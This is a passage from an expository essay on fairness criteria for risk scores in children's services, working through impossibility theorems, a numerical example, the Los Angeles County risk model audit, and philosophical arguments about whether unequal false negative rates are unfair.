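Chouldechova's identity applies once an agency has chosen whom to flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They consider three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within groups
- children in need have the same average score in both groups
- children not in need have the same average score in both groups

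They prove that all three conditions can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the base rates are equal. They also prove that the conditions can nearly hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Pleiss and colleagues give a geometric proof. They extend the two error rates to scores. The score-based false negative rate is the average of 1 − score among children in need, so it is 0 if they all score 1. The score-based false positive rate is the average score among children not in need.

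In group A the scores add up to 400, the number of children in need, as calibration requires. The scores of the children in need add up to 244 (40 × 0.1 + 120 × 0.4 + 240 × 0.8), which is 156 less than the 400 they would total under perfect prediction. The scores of the children not in need therefore add up to 156. Dividing 156 by the 400 children in need gives a score-based false negative rate of 0.39, and dividing it by the 600 others gives a score-based false positive rate of 0.26. In group B the corresponding amount is 112, and the rates are 112/200 = 0.56 and 112/800 = 0.14.

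For any group with calibrated scores, then,

score-based FNR = (1 − p)/p × score-based FPR.

On a graph with the false positive rate along the bottom and the false negative rate up the side, this is a straight line through the origin, with a slope of 1.5 for group A and 4 for group B. Better information moves a group down its line towards the origin, where prediction is perfect. Worse information moves it up the line, at most to the point where every child gets the group's average score. Lines with different slopes cross only at the origin, so two groups with different base rates can match on both error rates only if prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the groups share a line and there is no conflict.

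*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that equal error rates also conflict with a weaker form of calibration. It adds that agencies cannot avoid this conflict by cleaning their data. When base rates differ between groups, removing all trace of group from the records, both overall and among children with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps to predict need.

### What the theorems leave open

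Calibrated scores can have equal false negative rates across groups, because the theorems rule out calibration only when the false positive rates must be equal too. On the graph, two groups with equal false negative rates lie at the same height, and a horizontal line crosses both sloping lines. Pleiss and colleagues show that calibration and equal false negative rates are compatible if the scores for the better-predicted group can be made less accurate until the rates match. The false positive rates then differ.

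An agency can also equalise the error rates of its decisions while keeping its scores calibrated. Rule 2 does this by setting a different threshold for each group, which leaves the scores unchanged. Every child who scored 0.8 before still scores 0.8, and 80 in 100 of them are still in need in both groups. Rule 3 equalises both error rates using the same calibrated scores, with a threshold of 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) credits Reich and Vijaykumar with showing in 2020 that the two aims are compatible if pursued at different stages. A correction that alters the scores, like the one in Oregon, can leave them uncalibrated.

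Rule 3 gives up equal precision, so flags may be more reliable in one group than in another. How much this matters depends on what staff see. A caseworker who sees a calibrated score of 0.4 beside the flag can read it as the same level of risk whichever group the child is in. If the screen shows only the flag, a caseworker who learns that flags are less reliable in group B has a reason to interpret them differently by group, just as with uncalibrated scores.

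A single threshold does not guarantee equal precision either. As Chouldechova points out, precision is an average over everyone at or above the threshold, and the mix of scores in that range can differ between groups. In the worked example, a common threshold of 0.4 happens to give 60% precision in both groups, because each has as many children at 0.4 as at 0.8. If group B had 300 children at 0.4 instead of 100, its precision would be 50%, although every score would still be calibrated.

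### The price of equal precision

An agency might require both equal false negative rates and equally reliable flags. Suppose flags must be right 80% of the time, as under Rule 1. The agency can then flag only children who score 0.8, and the lowest false negative rate it can reach in both groups is 60%. The allocation that achieves this, Rule 4, uses the levelling down described in the previous section. It gives 200 places to group A and 100 to group B, and leaves 100 empty.

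| Rule 4 | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| In need and reached (TP) | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| In need and missed (FN) | 240 | 120 | 360 |
| False negative rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 6.7% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
| False omission rate | 30% | 13.3% | 21.2% |

Rule 4 reaches 240 children in need, compared with 320 under Rule 1. The false positive rates still differ because, by the identity, when precision and false negative rates are equal, false positive rates are proportional to the odds of need, p/(1 − p), which here are 2/3 and 1/4. An unflagged child is also more than twice as likely to be in need in group A.

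The agency could fill all 400 places if it accepted less reliable flags, but it would have to deliberately pass over some higher-risk children in group A and support lower-risk ones instead. Group B would get about 133 places, 100 for its children at 0.8 and 33 for children at 0.4. Group A would get about 267 places, 200 for children at 0.8 and 67 for children at 0.4, while another 100 of its children at 0.8 would get none. Precision would be 70% and the false negative rate about 53% in both groups. The agency would reach 280 children in need, compared with 300 under Rule 2, which also uses 400 places.

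### Withholding scores at random

Pleiss and colleagues worked out the best way to equalise one score-based error rate while keeping the scores calibrated. They assume that the agency has already made each group's scores as good as it can, so the only remaining option is to make the scores worse in the group with the lower error rate. Their method replaces the scores of some randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because a random selection of children from group A has, on average, the same 40% base rate as the whole group.

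In the worked example, group A has a score-based false negative rate of 0.39 and group B has 0.56. If every child in group A had a score of 0.4, the rate there would be 0.60. The share of scores to withhold is the gap between the groups divided by the amount the rate could rise:

(0.56 − 0.39) / (0.60 − 0.39) = 0.17 / 0.21, or about 81%.

The agency would have to withhold about four in five of group A's scores. Group A's score-based false positive rate would also rise from 0.26 to 0.37, while group B's would stay at 0.14. If group B's false negative rate had been above 0.60, even withholding every score in group A would not have closed the gap.

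Acting on these scores does further damage. Only about 57 of the 300 children in group A who scored 0.8 would still have that score. With 400 places, the agency would flag them and the 100 children in group B who score 0.8, and fill the remaining places from nearly a thousand children who now score 0.4. It could expect to reach about 223 children in need, fewer than under Rule 4. If it filled the remaining places by lottery, the false negative rates of the decisions would be about 67% in group A and 55% in group B. Equal score-based rates therefore do not lead to equal rates of missed children, and here the gap reverses.

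Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets, choosing a suitable error to equalise in each.

- The task in the first was to predict which adults earn more than $50,000. They equalised the score-based false negative rate between women and men, and the scores stayed roughly calibrated. But the gap in false positive rates widened, and errors rose overall.
- The second was about heart disease in middle-aged and older adults. They weighted a missed diagnosis three times as heavily as a false alarm. The weighted costs were already almost equal, so the method changed little. This was the only case in which it added hardly any error.
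- In the third, the COMPAS data, they tried to equalise false positive rates between Black and white defendants. It was impossible, because matching the higher rate would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving everybody the group average.

They call their own method unsatisfactory because it closes the gap only by making predictions worse for one group, and because it does so at random, so two children with identical files can get different scores. A better method might spread the loss more evenly within the group, but under their assumption no method could make fewer errors overall. They conclude that an agency would often do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a mixture of the two.

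The assumption that the scores cannot improve deserves more scrutiny in children's services, where it may be possible to keep better records. In the previous section's example, better information about group B would lower its score-based false negative rate from 0.56 to 0.48, closing nearly half the gap without taking information away from anyone. Pleiss and colleagues recommend the same approach for COMPAS, where they think better data or more useful features would help most.

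### How accuracy limits total unfairness

The impossibility theorems show that some unfairness remains, but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin calculate the amount for scores that are calibrated across the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. They add together the gap in average scores among children in need, the gap among children not in need, and the miscalibration within groups, each with a weight. The weights are larger where there are more people and where both groups are well represented. The total, which they call the total unfairness budget, is always

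mean squared error × [P(group A | Y = 1) − P(group A | Y = 0)].

The mean squared error is the average of (Y − score)², so it is 0 for perfect predictions. The term in brackets measures how much more common group A is among children in need than among the others. If either term is 0, the total is also 0, which gives the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues as a special case.

In the worked example the mean squared error is 0.134. Group A makes up two-thirds of the children in need and three-sevenths of the rest, a difference of 0.238, so the total is 0.134 × 0.238, or about 0.032. Miscalibration within groups contributes nothing because the scores are calibrated. The gap among children in need (0.61 against 0.44) accounts for 0.011, and the gap among the others (0.26 against 0.14) accounts for 0.021. Withholding 81% of group A's scores removes the first gap, but it raises the mean squared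 error to 0.168 and the total to 0.040, all of which comes from the gap among children not in need.

Elzayn and Goldin found the same pattern in experiments on COMPAS and three other standard datasets. Total unfairness fell as they gave their models more information. Methods from the fairness toolkits Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 mostly reduced one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and the methods that lowered accuracy tended to increase total unfairness. They conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements.

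That holds for their total, but the gap in false negative rates, which matters to an agency concerned about missed children, can still grow as the total falls, because the gaps carry plus and minus signs and can cancel. If the agency obtained perfect information about group A and nothing new about group B, the total would drop from 0.032 to 0.013, but the gap in score-based false negative rates would more than triple, from 0.17 to 0.56. The total would fall because group A would now have the lower false positive rate, which offsets part of the larger gap among children in need. The paper does not claim that such offsets are ethically acceptable.

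A version for yes-or-no decisions replaces miscalibration with gaps in precision and in the false omission rate. Rule 3 has no gap in either error rate, so its whole total of 0.036 comes from the other two gaps, with one-third from precision among flagged children and two-thirds from the false omission rate among children the agency leaves alone. Rule 1 has almost the same total, 0.035, but nearly half of it comes from gaps in the error rates.

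### Decisions that mean the same thing in every group

An agency that puts calibration first might want a flag, or the absence of one, to mean the same thing in every group, as a calibrated score does. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, therefore study decisions with the same precision and the same false omission rate in every group. They give an exact method for finding the best such rule from calibrated scores, without retraining the model.

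Accuracy fell only slightly in their tests. On credit scores, 91% of the white people whom the most accurate rule expected to repay did so, but only 79% of the Black people did. A rule with 91% precision for both groups lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. On census data about the income of men and women, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 81.7%, and the remaining gaps averaged half a percentage point or less. However, the best rule often includes a lottery in one of the groups, because a threshold alone can't give the required figures. Some people with lower scores are then chosen over people with higher ones, an objection that also applies to the method of Pleiss and colleagues.

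The requirement is also at odds with equal false negative rates. A group's base rate is an average of its precision and its false omission rate (FOR), weighted by the shares of children flagged and not flagged. If both figures are the same in every group, it follows that

1 − FNR = PPV/(PPV − FOR) × (1 − FOR/p).

The right-hand side increases with the base rate p, so the group with more need has the lower false negative rate, unless the false omission rate is 0, in which case the agency misses nobody. With 800 places and a common threshold of 0.4, the worked example meets the requirement exactly, because precision is 60% and the false omission rate is 10% in both groups. But the agency misses 10% of the children in need in group A and 40% in group B.

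With 400 places the result is starker. In group B, 20% of children are in need, so any flags there that do better than chance bring the false omission rate below 20%. To get below 20% in group A, the agency would have to flag more than 400 children in that group alone. So unless it chooses no better than chance, the agency can use all 400 places and have equal false omission rates only by giving every place to group A. It would then reach 280 children in need, and all 200 children in need in group B would go without a place.

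Benger and Ligett can also search for the rule that comes closest to equalised odds while still meeting their requirement. They found that this rule often performs about as well as the most accurate one. An exact solution becomes harder to find as the number of groups grows, which matters for an agency that reports on four or five ethnic groups.

### The Los Angeles County audit

Los Angeles County has published the figures needed to compare precision with false negative rates in a model it uses. In August 2021, its child protection department began using a risk score in three offices for reports that the hotline had passed on for investigation. The score estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within 24 months. Investigations that score in the top 10% and involve a child aged 10 or younger are labelled "enhanced support", which calls for closer supervision and more effort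 to connect the family with services. Staff see the label but not the score.

Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022), in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, tested the model on 69,403 records held out of training. The model's 292 inputs did not include race or ethnicity, but the paper reports results by group, giving precision and the share of later placements that the label would have covered. The false negative rate is 100% minus that share, and the identity then gives the false positive rate.

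| Group | Base rate | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate, from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.7% | 58.0% | 51.6% | 8.6% |
| Hispanic | 13.3% | 56.2% | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| White | 12.9% | 53.3% | 58.2% | 5.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8.0% | 67.7% | 61.6% | 1.6% |
| All children | 13.8% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 4.9% |

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues conclude that the model is well calibrated for Black, Hispanic and white children because children with the label were about equally likely to enter foster care in each group. This is equal precision at one threshold, whereas calibration would require a similar match at every score. A match at every score matters less here because the label depends only on the top 10%. The higher precision for Asian and Pacific Islander children is based on only about 90 labelled records, so it may partly reflect chance.

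The false negative rates differ more. Among children who later entered foster care, the label would have missed about 63% of Hispanic children and 52% of Black children. A roughly calibrated score can be expected to produce this pattern when one group has a higher base rate. But base rates cannot explain all of the differences between groups, because Hispanic and white children have almost the same base rate (13.3% and 12.9%) and their false negative rates are nearly five points apart. The model also ranks white children somewhat more accurately. It scores a randomly chosen white child who was later placed in foster care above one who was not about 84.5% of the time, compared with 82.4% for Hispanic children. Better information about Hispanic families might therefore narrow the gap without any change in thresholds.

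Among children who did not enter foster care, however, Black children were about twice as likely as Hispanic children to have the label. Most of that difference in needless labels would remain if the county equalised both precision and false negative rates, because the odds of placement are 1.6 times as high for Black children. The county could close the gap in false negative rates by giving Hispanic children a lower threshold and Black children a higher one. The label would then be less reliable for Hispanic children, and staff who saw only the label could not tell whether it was the more or the less reliable kind.

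The county has since extended its use of the model to low risk scores. *Methodology Addendum* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that started in three offices in July 2025. The review selects investigations with risk scores in the bottom half that also meet other conditions, such as no allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff then consider whether they can close these cases without a full investigation. In the first five months, the review selected 378 of 2,005 investigations. All three offices reported that it sometimes selected neglect cases that needed investigating, typically because the family had little history on file and so got a low score.

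The relevant measure for this use is the false omission rate. Equal precision in the top 10% does not guarantee that this rate is equal across groups, since precision can match while the false omission rate differs, as under Rule 1. The county planned three months of monitoring from May 2026, linking the reviewed cases to later reports and investigations. Breaking those records down by group would show whether acting on a low score is equally safe for children in every group.

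## Are unequal false negative rates unfair?

Under Rule 2 the agency misses half of the children in need in each group and reaches 300 of them in total, 20 fewer than under Rule 1. It needs a reason to accept that loss, and the usual one is that the gap under Rule 1, 40% against 60%, is unfair to the children in group B. The argument has four premises:

1. Children in equal need have an equal claim to support.
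2. A rule that misses children in need more often in one group honours that group's claims less.
3. A difference of this kind needs a justification.
4. Better accuracy for the whole population is not a sufficient justification.

If all four are true and nothing else justifies the gap, Rule 1 is unfair. Much of the published debate is about COMPAS and false positives, but most of its arguments apply equally to children an agency misses.

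### The case for the test

The version closest to child support comes from Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*. Their principle compares people who are equally deserving, in a broad sense that can include being equally in need. It requires them to have the same expected benefit whichever group they belong to:

E(U | J = j, G = g) = E(U | J = j, G = g′), for every j and every pair of groups g and g′.

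J is whatever justifies giving somebody more of a good, U is the benefit of the decision, and G is the group. If J is need and U is the flag, the formula requires children in need to have the same chance of a flag in every group, which is the test of equal false negative rates. In one of their examples, a scheme gives welfare assistance to 80% of the boys in need but only 70% of the girls in need. They think this seems unfair even to someone who knows that gender does not cause the gap, as long as its actual cause is reliably linked to gender.

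The principle covers only socially salient groups, meaning groups that matter to how people treat one another in many areas of life. If a rule happened to miss more children born on odd dates, Loi and colleagues would call that bad luck. They support the principle by appealing to intuitions about such cases, and say they do not offer a deeper argument for why inequality between groups matters.

Hardt and colleagues, who introduced the test, also argued that requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the decision maker, who can respond by predicting better. The worked example shows this incentive. If better files moved 50 of group B's children from 0.4 to 0.8 and the other 50 to 0, an agency that had to equalise the rates would reach 320 children in need instead of 300. An agency using a single threshold would reach 320 with or without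 the better files, so it would not have this reason to improve them.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. As Loi and Heitz report the argument in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), unequal error rates are objectionable when they imply that the moral importance of one error relative to the other depends on a person's group. Under Rule 1 the ratio is 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 24 in group B, although the agency weighs the two errors the same way in both groups, because it uses the same threshold of 0.8. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, and here it would wrongly suggest that the agency cares much more about avoiding needless flags in group B.

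Under the doctrine of disparate impact, American law also prohibits practices that have an unjustifiable adverse effect on a protected group, whatever the intention behind them. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020) gives this as one consideration in favour of equalised odds. The paper compares people who would have had the same outcome without any intervention. This is the right comparison for children, because a child helped by a service may never show the outcome that the service was meant to prevent.

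Under the law, however, a disparity can be justified if the factor behind it is a good predictor. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the same disparity would have been legal if the diploma had been necessary for success. A risk score that predicts need is more like a relevant qualification than like Duke Power's diploma. The doctrine also applies only in certain fields, such as employment and housing.

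### Would the child have done better in the other group?

The philosopher Robert Long, in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that equal error rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. In his example, a teacher grades two sections of a course in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in Section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in Section 2, 4 of them wrongly, so a B is the right grade 80% of the time in both sections. But among students who deserved an A, 10% get a B in Section 1 (2 of 20) and 40% in Section 2 (4 of 10).

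Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B, and complains that he would have been safer in Section 1. Long replies that the teacher would have read the same paper in the same way there, so Filbert can complain about the mistake but not about unfairness to Section 2. More generally, Long argues that an inequality gives nobody a complaint of unfairness if it gives nobody a reason to wish they were in the other group, and that a procedure is not unfair to a group if nobody has such a complaint about it.

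This seriously challenges the premise that Rule 1 honours group B's claims less. Under Rule 1, a child in need in group B who scores 0.4 gets no place, but neither does a child with the same score in group A. Rule 2, however, gives children in group A a reason to want to be in group B. Under Rule 2, a child who scores 0.4 has no chance of a place in group A and a one in two chance in group B. A child who scores 0.8 has a five in six chance in group A and is certain of a place in group B.

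Long's comparison keeps Filbert's paper the same when Filbert changes sections. A child's file is the equivalent of the paper, but the child's group can affect what is in the file. If teachers and health visitors see more of the families in group A, a child from group B might have had a fuller file and a higher score if they had grown up in group A with the same troubles at home. That child has a reason to prefer group A. Whether Long's argument defeats the premise therefore depends on why group B's children in need have low scores.

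The reply relies on a different standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires a prediction to be the same as it would have been had the person belonged to another group. According to *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness* (2023), in some realistic circumstances any algorithm that meets this standard violates both equalised odds and equal precision. An agency that corrected its files to meet the standard could therefore still have unequal false negative rates.

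Long also explains why equal rates seem fair. If the agency knew which 600 children were in need and had 400 places, it should hold a lottery that gave each of them the same two-in-three chance, and a lottery that favoured one group would be unjust. Equal false negative rates resemble a fair lottery of this kind. But the agency has only scores and does not know who is in need, and with the scores it has under Rule 1 it can equalise the rates only by treating children with the same score differently.

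He accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. A high rate of mistakes in one community may do damage that grows with the rate, as could happen in a neighbourhood where many children in need get nothing. A gap in error rates can also be a sign of badly calibrated scores or deeper inequality. And if an error does more harm to children in one group, that harm, rather than the gap, can justify a different threshold for them.

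### Coins and rooms

The best-known argument against statistical tests of fairness is a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021).

- Each person gets a coin at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads.
- A random draw then sends each person to one of two rooms.
- An algorithm predicts whose coins will land heads. It reads the label, gives the person that number as a score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5.

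No algorithm could be expected to predict better than this one. It does not use the rooms to make its predictions, and the labels are not a proxy for them, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone because of their room. Hedden then chooses an arrangement of the coins and assumes that they land in the proportions on their labels.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
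| People whose coins land heads | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Predicted to land heads | 12 | 10 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |
| False omission rate | 12.5% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |

The false negative rates differ because the coins in Room 1 are easier to predict. Different base rates can't explain the gap, since the base rate is 50% in both rooms. Hedden lists eleven proposed conditions of fairness, and this algorithm satisfies calibration within groups but violates the other ten, including equal false negative rates. Hedden concludes that a criterion is not necessary for fairness if a perfectly fair algorithm can violate it.

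Hedden extends the argument beyond coins by imagining any calibrated algorithm that predicts any kind of behaviour, where the people it has scored are then randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody would say that the algorithm treats people unfairly because of their room.

Hedden's conclusion is only about predictions. Hedden says that unfairness can also lie in how people act on predictions or in the background conditions of society, and mentions setting different thresholds for different groups as one remedy. Rule 1 is a decision about who gets help, so someone could accept the argument about coins and still object to Rule 1.

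Three published replies deny that the coin example settles the question, even for predictions. Loi and colleagues reply that groups defined by room are not socially salient. A fair algorithm can have unequal error rates across rooms, or across Long's class sections, but it does not follow that it can have them across racial groups. They are right about the logic, but a defender of the test must still explain why salience matters. Loi and colleagues argue that it matters because lasting disadvantages between socially salient groups are a moral concern in themselves.

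Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that the label on a coin describes that coin alone, since anyone could establish it by tossing the coin many times. A child grows up only once, so a model has to estimate the child's chance of coming to harm from other children with similar records. Viganò and colleagues think this is wrong unless something outweighs it, usually the good that predictions do, because it treats a person as a specimen of a type. They suggest that this good may be enough only if the harm from errors is also proportionate across groups, and that a test such as equalised odds might define "proportionate".

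The reply reopens the question, because nearly every risk score for children uses other children's records. But it does not show that equal false negative rates are the right test, and Viganò and colleagues say they are not claiming to know which test is right. It also relies on a duty to treat people as individuals, which some philosophers reject, arguing that all judgement about individuals involves generalising.

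A third reply, David Gray Grant's 2023 defence of equalised odds, changes the test by treating whether a person qualifies for a decision as a fact already settled when the decision is made. In some cases that fact is a disposition, such as a high risk. In the coin example, the person with a coin labelled 0.6 then counts as a heads person however the coin lands, so the algorithm classifies everybody correctly and the error rates are zero in both rooms. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu 2024) counts Grant among the philosophers who have tried to restore criteria that others had downgraded.

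Grant's version greatly changes the result of the worked example. If the scores are the children's true chances, and a child with a chance of 0.4 or more has a claim to support, then group A has 600 children with a claim, and Rule 1 reaches 300 of them. Group B has 200, and Rule 1 reaches 100. The rule misses half in each group, so the gap between 40% and 60% disappears. The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers, but the reason for the change is general. The original rates count children with a score of 0.1 who later turned out to be in need, and there are proportionally more of them in group B. On Grant's version, these children had no stronger claim than anyone else with a chance of 0.1.

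If need is already a fact when the agency decides, the original false negative rates are the right ones. A child who is being neglected today is in need now, and a score of 0.1 means only that the agency doesn't know it. Equal need gives an equal claim, but "need" can mean either a high risk of a future event or a present condition that the agency has failed to see. Unequal false negative rates are therefore much more troubling for a hotline, where callers mostly report what is already happening, than for a programme that tries to predict which five-year-olds will leave school without qualifications.

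### How risk is spread within a group

Corbett-Davies and Goel call their general explanation of why error rates differ the problem of infra-marginality. They think a rule is fair when it treats marginal cases, here children whose scores are right at the threshold, the same in every group. Rule 1 does this, since the lowest score that earns a place is 0.8 in both groups. But error rates also depend on children far from the threshold. In group B, 80 of the 200 children in need score 0.1, compared with 40 of the 400 in group A. Rule 1 misses all of these children, which adds 40 percentage points to group B's false negative rate and only 10 to group A's.

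On this view, an agency that measures each child's risk accurately should expect a gap in false negative rates. Closing the gap means classifying some low-risk children in one group as high-risk, or some high-risk children in the other as low-risk, which can harm members of every group.

The objection is sound, but it assumes that the scores are as good as they could be. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves illustrate this with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A bank could estimate risk from the applicant's neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated and the bank can apply a single threshold, but it will still turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in high-risk areas. They add that a developer could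 do the same harm by accidentally leaving out important predictors.

Group B's low scores may likewise come from incomplete files. Unequal false negative rates cannot show whether this is so, but they give an agency a reason to compare how complete its files are in each group before it attributes the gap to differences between the children.

Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to make the rival criteria compatible by comparing similar people across groups. In one of Beigang's examples, an algorithm makes more false positives in one ethnic group only because it is biased against young people and that group has more of them. Beigang does not consider the algorithm unfair to the ethnic group. The worked example shows how this approach can reconcile the criteria. Among children in need who score 0.8, Rule 1 misses nobody in either group, and among those who score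 0.4 or 0.1, it misses everyone in both. When children with the same score are compared, the false negative rates are equal across the groups, and so is the precision of the flags.

Loi and colleagues disagree about the ethnic group. They think the algorithm is unfair to it even if the cause is age, so long as the link between age and ethnicity is a stable fact about that society. Another difficulty is deciding which children count as alike. Matching them by score assumes that the score is the right basis for comparison. If the agency matched them by what was happening at home, and group B's files contained less information, the gap might return.

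### Whether reaching more children justifies the gap

The premise that accuracy is not a sufficient justification is most plausible when the benefit of accuracy is convenience for the agency, such as fewer wasted visits. In the worked example, the benefit is that 20 more children in need get support, and they have the same claim to it as any other child in need. Rule 1 meets 320 of the 600 claims and Rule 2 meets 300, so an agency that considered only the number of claims met would choose Rule 1. To prefer Rule 2, it has to think that how unmet claims are distributed across groups also matters.

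Loi and colleagues defend that view by separating just outcomes from fair procedures. They count every child in need who goes without support as an unjust outcome, but they call a procedure unfair only if it tends to leave one salient group with more than its share of such outcomes. A lottery among all 2,000 children would be fair in this sense. Each child would have a 20% chance of a place, the false negative rate would be 80% in both groups, and the agency could expect to reach about 120 children in need. They expect a fair rule that still uses predictions to do better than a lottery and worse than the rule that minimises injustice. Rule 2 fits this pattern, reaching 300 children in need. They do not say how many more children in need could justifiably go without support to make the distribution fair.

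The idea of equal claims can also lead to a much stricter test. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equally strong claims to something and there is not enough for all of them, fairness requires giving each an equal chance. Rule 2 does not do this. In group B, a child in need is certain of a place with a score of 0.8, has an even chance with 0.4, and has no chance with 0.1. The common rate of 50% is an average over children with very different chances. Some philosophers have used Broome's theory to support equal error rates, but Loi and colleagues think it requires far more than any of the statistical tests can deliver, and they do not rely on it.

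Averages can also hide losses within a group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness make certain subgroups significantly worse off. Under Rule 2, 50 children in group A with scores of 0.8 are worse off, and 40 of them are in need. If the gap between the groups exists only because the future is hard to predict, this seems too much to ask of them. The case for Rule 2 is better if the gap exists because the agency has neglected to learn about group B, though even then the 50 children are not responsible for that neglect.

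### Calibration as the test of fairness

Many critics of equal error rates think that fairness instead requires calibrated scores or equally reliable flags. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) defends the strictest form of this view, in which equal predictive values are the only formal criterion a fair procedure has to meet. Hinsch treats other objections to unequal results as questions of distributive justice. Under the impossibility theorems, an agency cannot equalize precision and both error rates when base rates differ, so a defender of equal false negative rates has to answer the argument that calibration matters more.

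The usual argument is that calibrated scores mean the same thing in every group. Hedden and Long make this a point about fairness rather than trust in the scores. Hedden says that relying on a score that means different things for different groups would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Long adds that if a score overstates the risk of Black defendants, a judge who applies one cutoff to everyone might as well have set a lower cutoff for Black defendants.

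Hu argues that calibration does not guarantee that a score means the same thing across groups, because every person belongs to many groups. Suppose that, of the 100 children in group B who score 0.4, the 50 with a real risk of 0.8 live in temporary housing and the 50 with a real risk of 0 have settled homes. The scores are still calibrated within group B, but a score of 0.4 now means an 80% risk for a child in temporary housing and no risk for a child in a settled home. There is no mathematical reason why the child's race or gender, rather than housing, should determine what the score means.

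Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Calibration cannot solve it in general, because only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, one can form a group of exactly the people it gets wrong. Hu's objection undermines the claim that calibration protects individuals in a way that other tests do not.

Hu extends the objection to other group statistics, including error rates. Group B's false negative rate of 60% is not the chance that a particular child in need will go without support. For a child who scores 0.8, that chance is zero. A defender of equal false negative rates therefore has to say that the test is about the standing of groups and their typical members. Loi and colleagues do say this, but their argument then rests less on each child's own claim to support than its opening premise suggests.

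Lippert-Rasmussen also questions calibration in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, arguing that in ordinary settings such as hiring, people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. Lippert-Rasmussen finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Hellman objects that predictive accuracy bears mainly on what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is largely about what to do. A caseworker needs a reliable score to know how worried to be about a child, but a reliable score does not show whether the agency has shared out its places fairly among the children it has reason to worry about.

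### Films and prisoners

Loi and Heitz argue, using two cases, that neither test is right everywhere. In one, Ann and Bob get film recommendations with a score for how likely they are to enjoy each film. A film they enjoy is worth +1, a film they dislike −1, and staying away 0, so they should watch a film whenever their chance of enjoying it is above 0.5. Ann's scores are calibrated. Bob's are not, but he doesn't know it, so he will wrongly watch some films and wrongly skip others. If the system gives all men miscalibrated scores like Bob's, it discriminates against men.

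Equal error rates would not fix this. Suppose the system leads men and women to make the same number of bad choices, but the men's bad choices are films they had a 10% chance of enjoying, while the women's are films they had a 40% chance of enjoying. The average loss per bad choice is then 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In Loi and Heitz's other case, a judge decides which prisoners to release. Prisoners who would not reoffend are harmed if the judge keeps them in prison, and the harm is the same for each of them. If the judge keeps the same share of these prisoners in prison among men as among women, the expected harm is equal for both sexes. The labels "high risk" and "low risk" may then be less reliable for one sex, but Loi and Heitz don't consider this discrimination, because neither group is worse off.

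An agency that decides which children get a place is like the judge. The children do not use the scores, and what matters to them is whether they get support. A service that showed parents a score and let them decide whether to ask for help would be more like the film recommendations, so calibration would matter most.

However, the result in the judge's case depends on whose harm one averages. Loi and Heitz average only over prisoners who would not reoffend, on the grounds that they and prisoners who would reoffend may deserve different treatment. If they averaged over all prisoners, the expected harm would also depend on the base rate, so equal error rates would no longer make the expected harm equal. The same is true for children. Under Rule 1, the agency misses 16% of all the children in group A and 12% of those in group B. On that measure group A is worse off, and Rule 2 leaves it even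 worse off.

### Two ways to count missed need

The two rules therefore look quite different depending on which children are in the denominator.

| | Rule 1: group A | Rule 1: group B | Rule 2: group A | Rule 2: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, as a share of children in need (false negative rate) | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Missed, as a share of children not flagged (false omission rate) | 22.9% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 11.8% |
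| Missed, as a share of all children | 16% | 12% | 20% | 10% |

Rule 2 closes the gap in false negative rates but widens the gap in false omission rates from under 10 percentage points to about 15. Both measures are correct, and choosing between them is a moral question.

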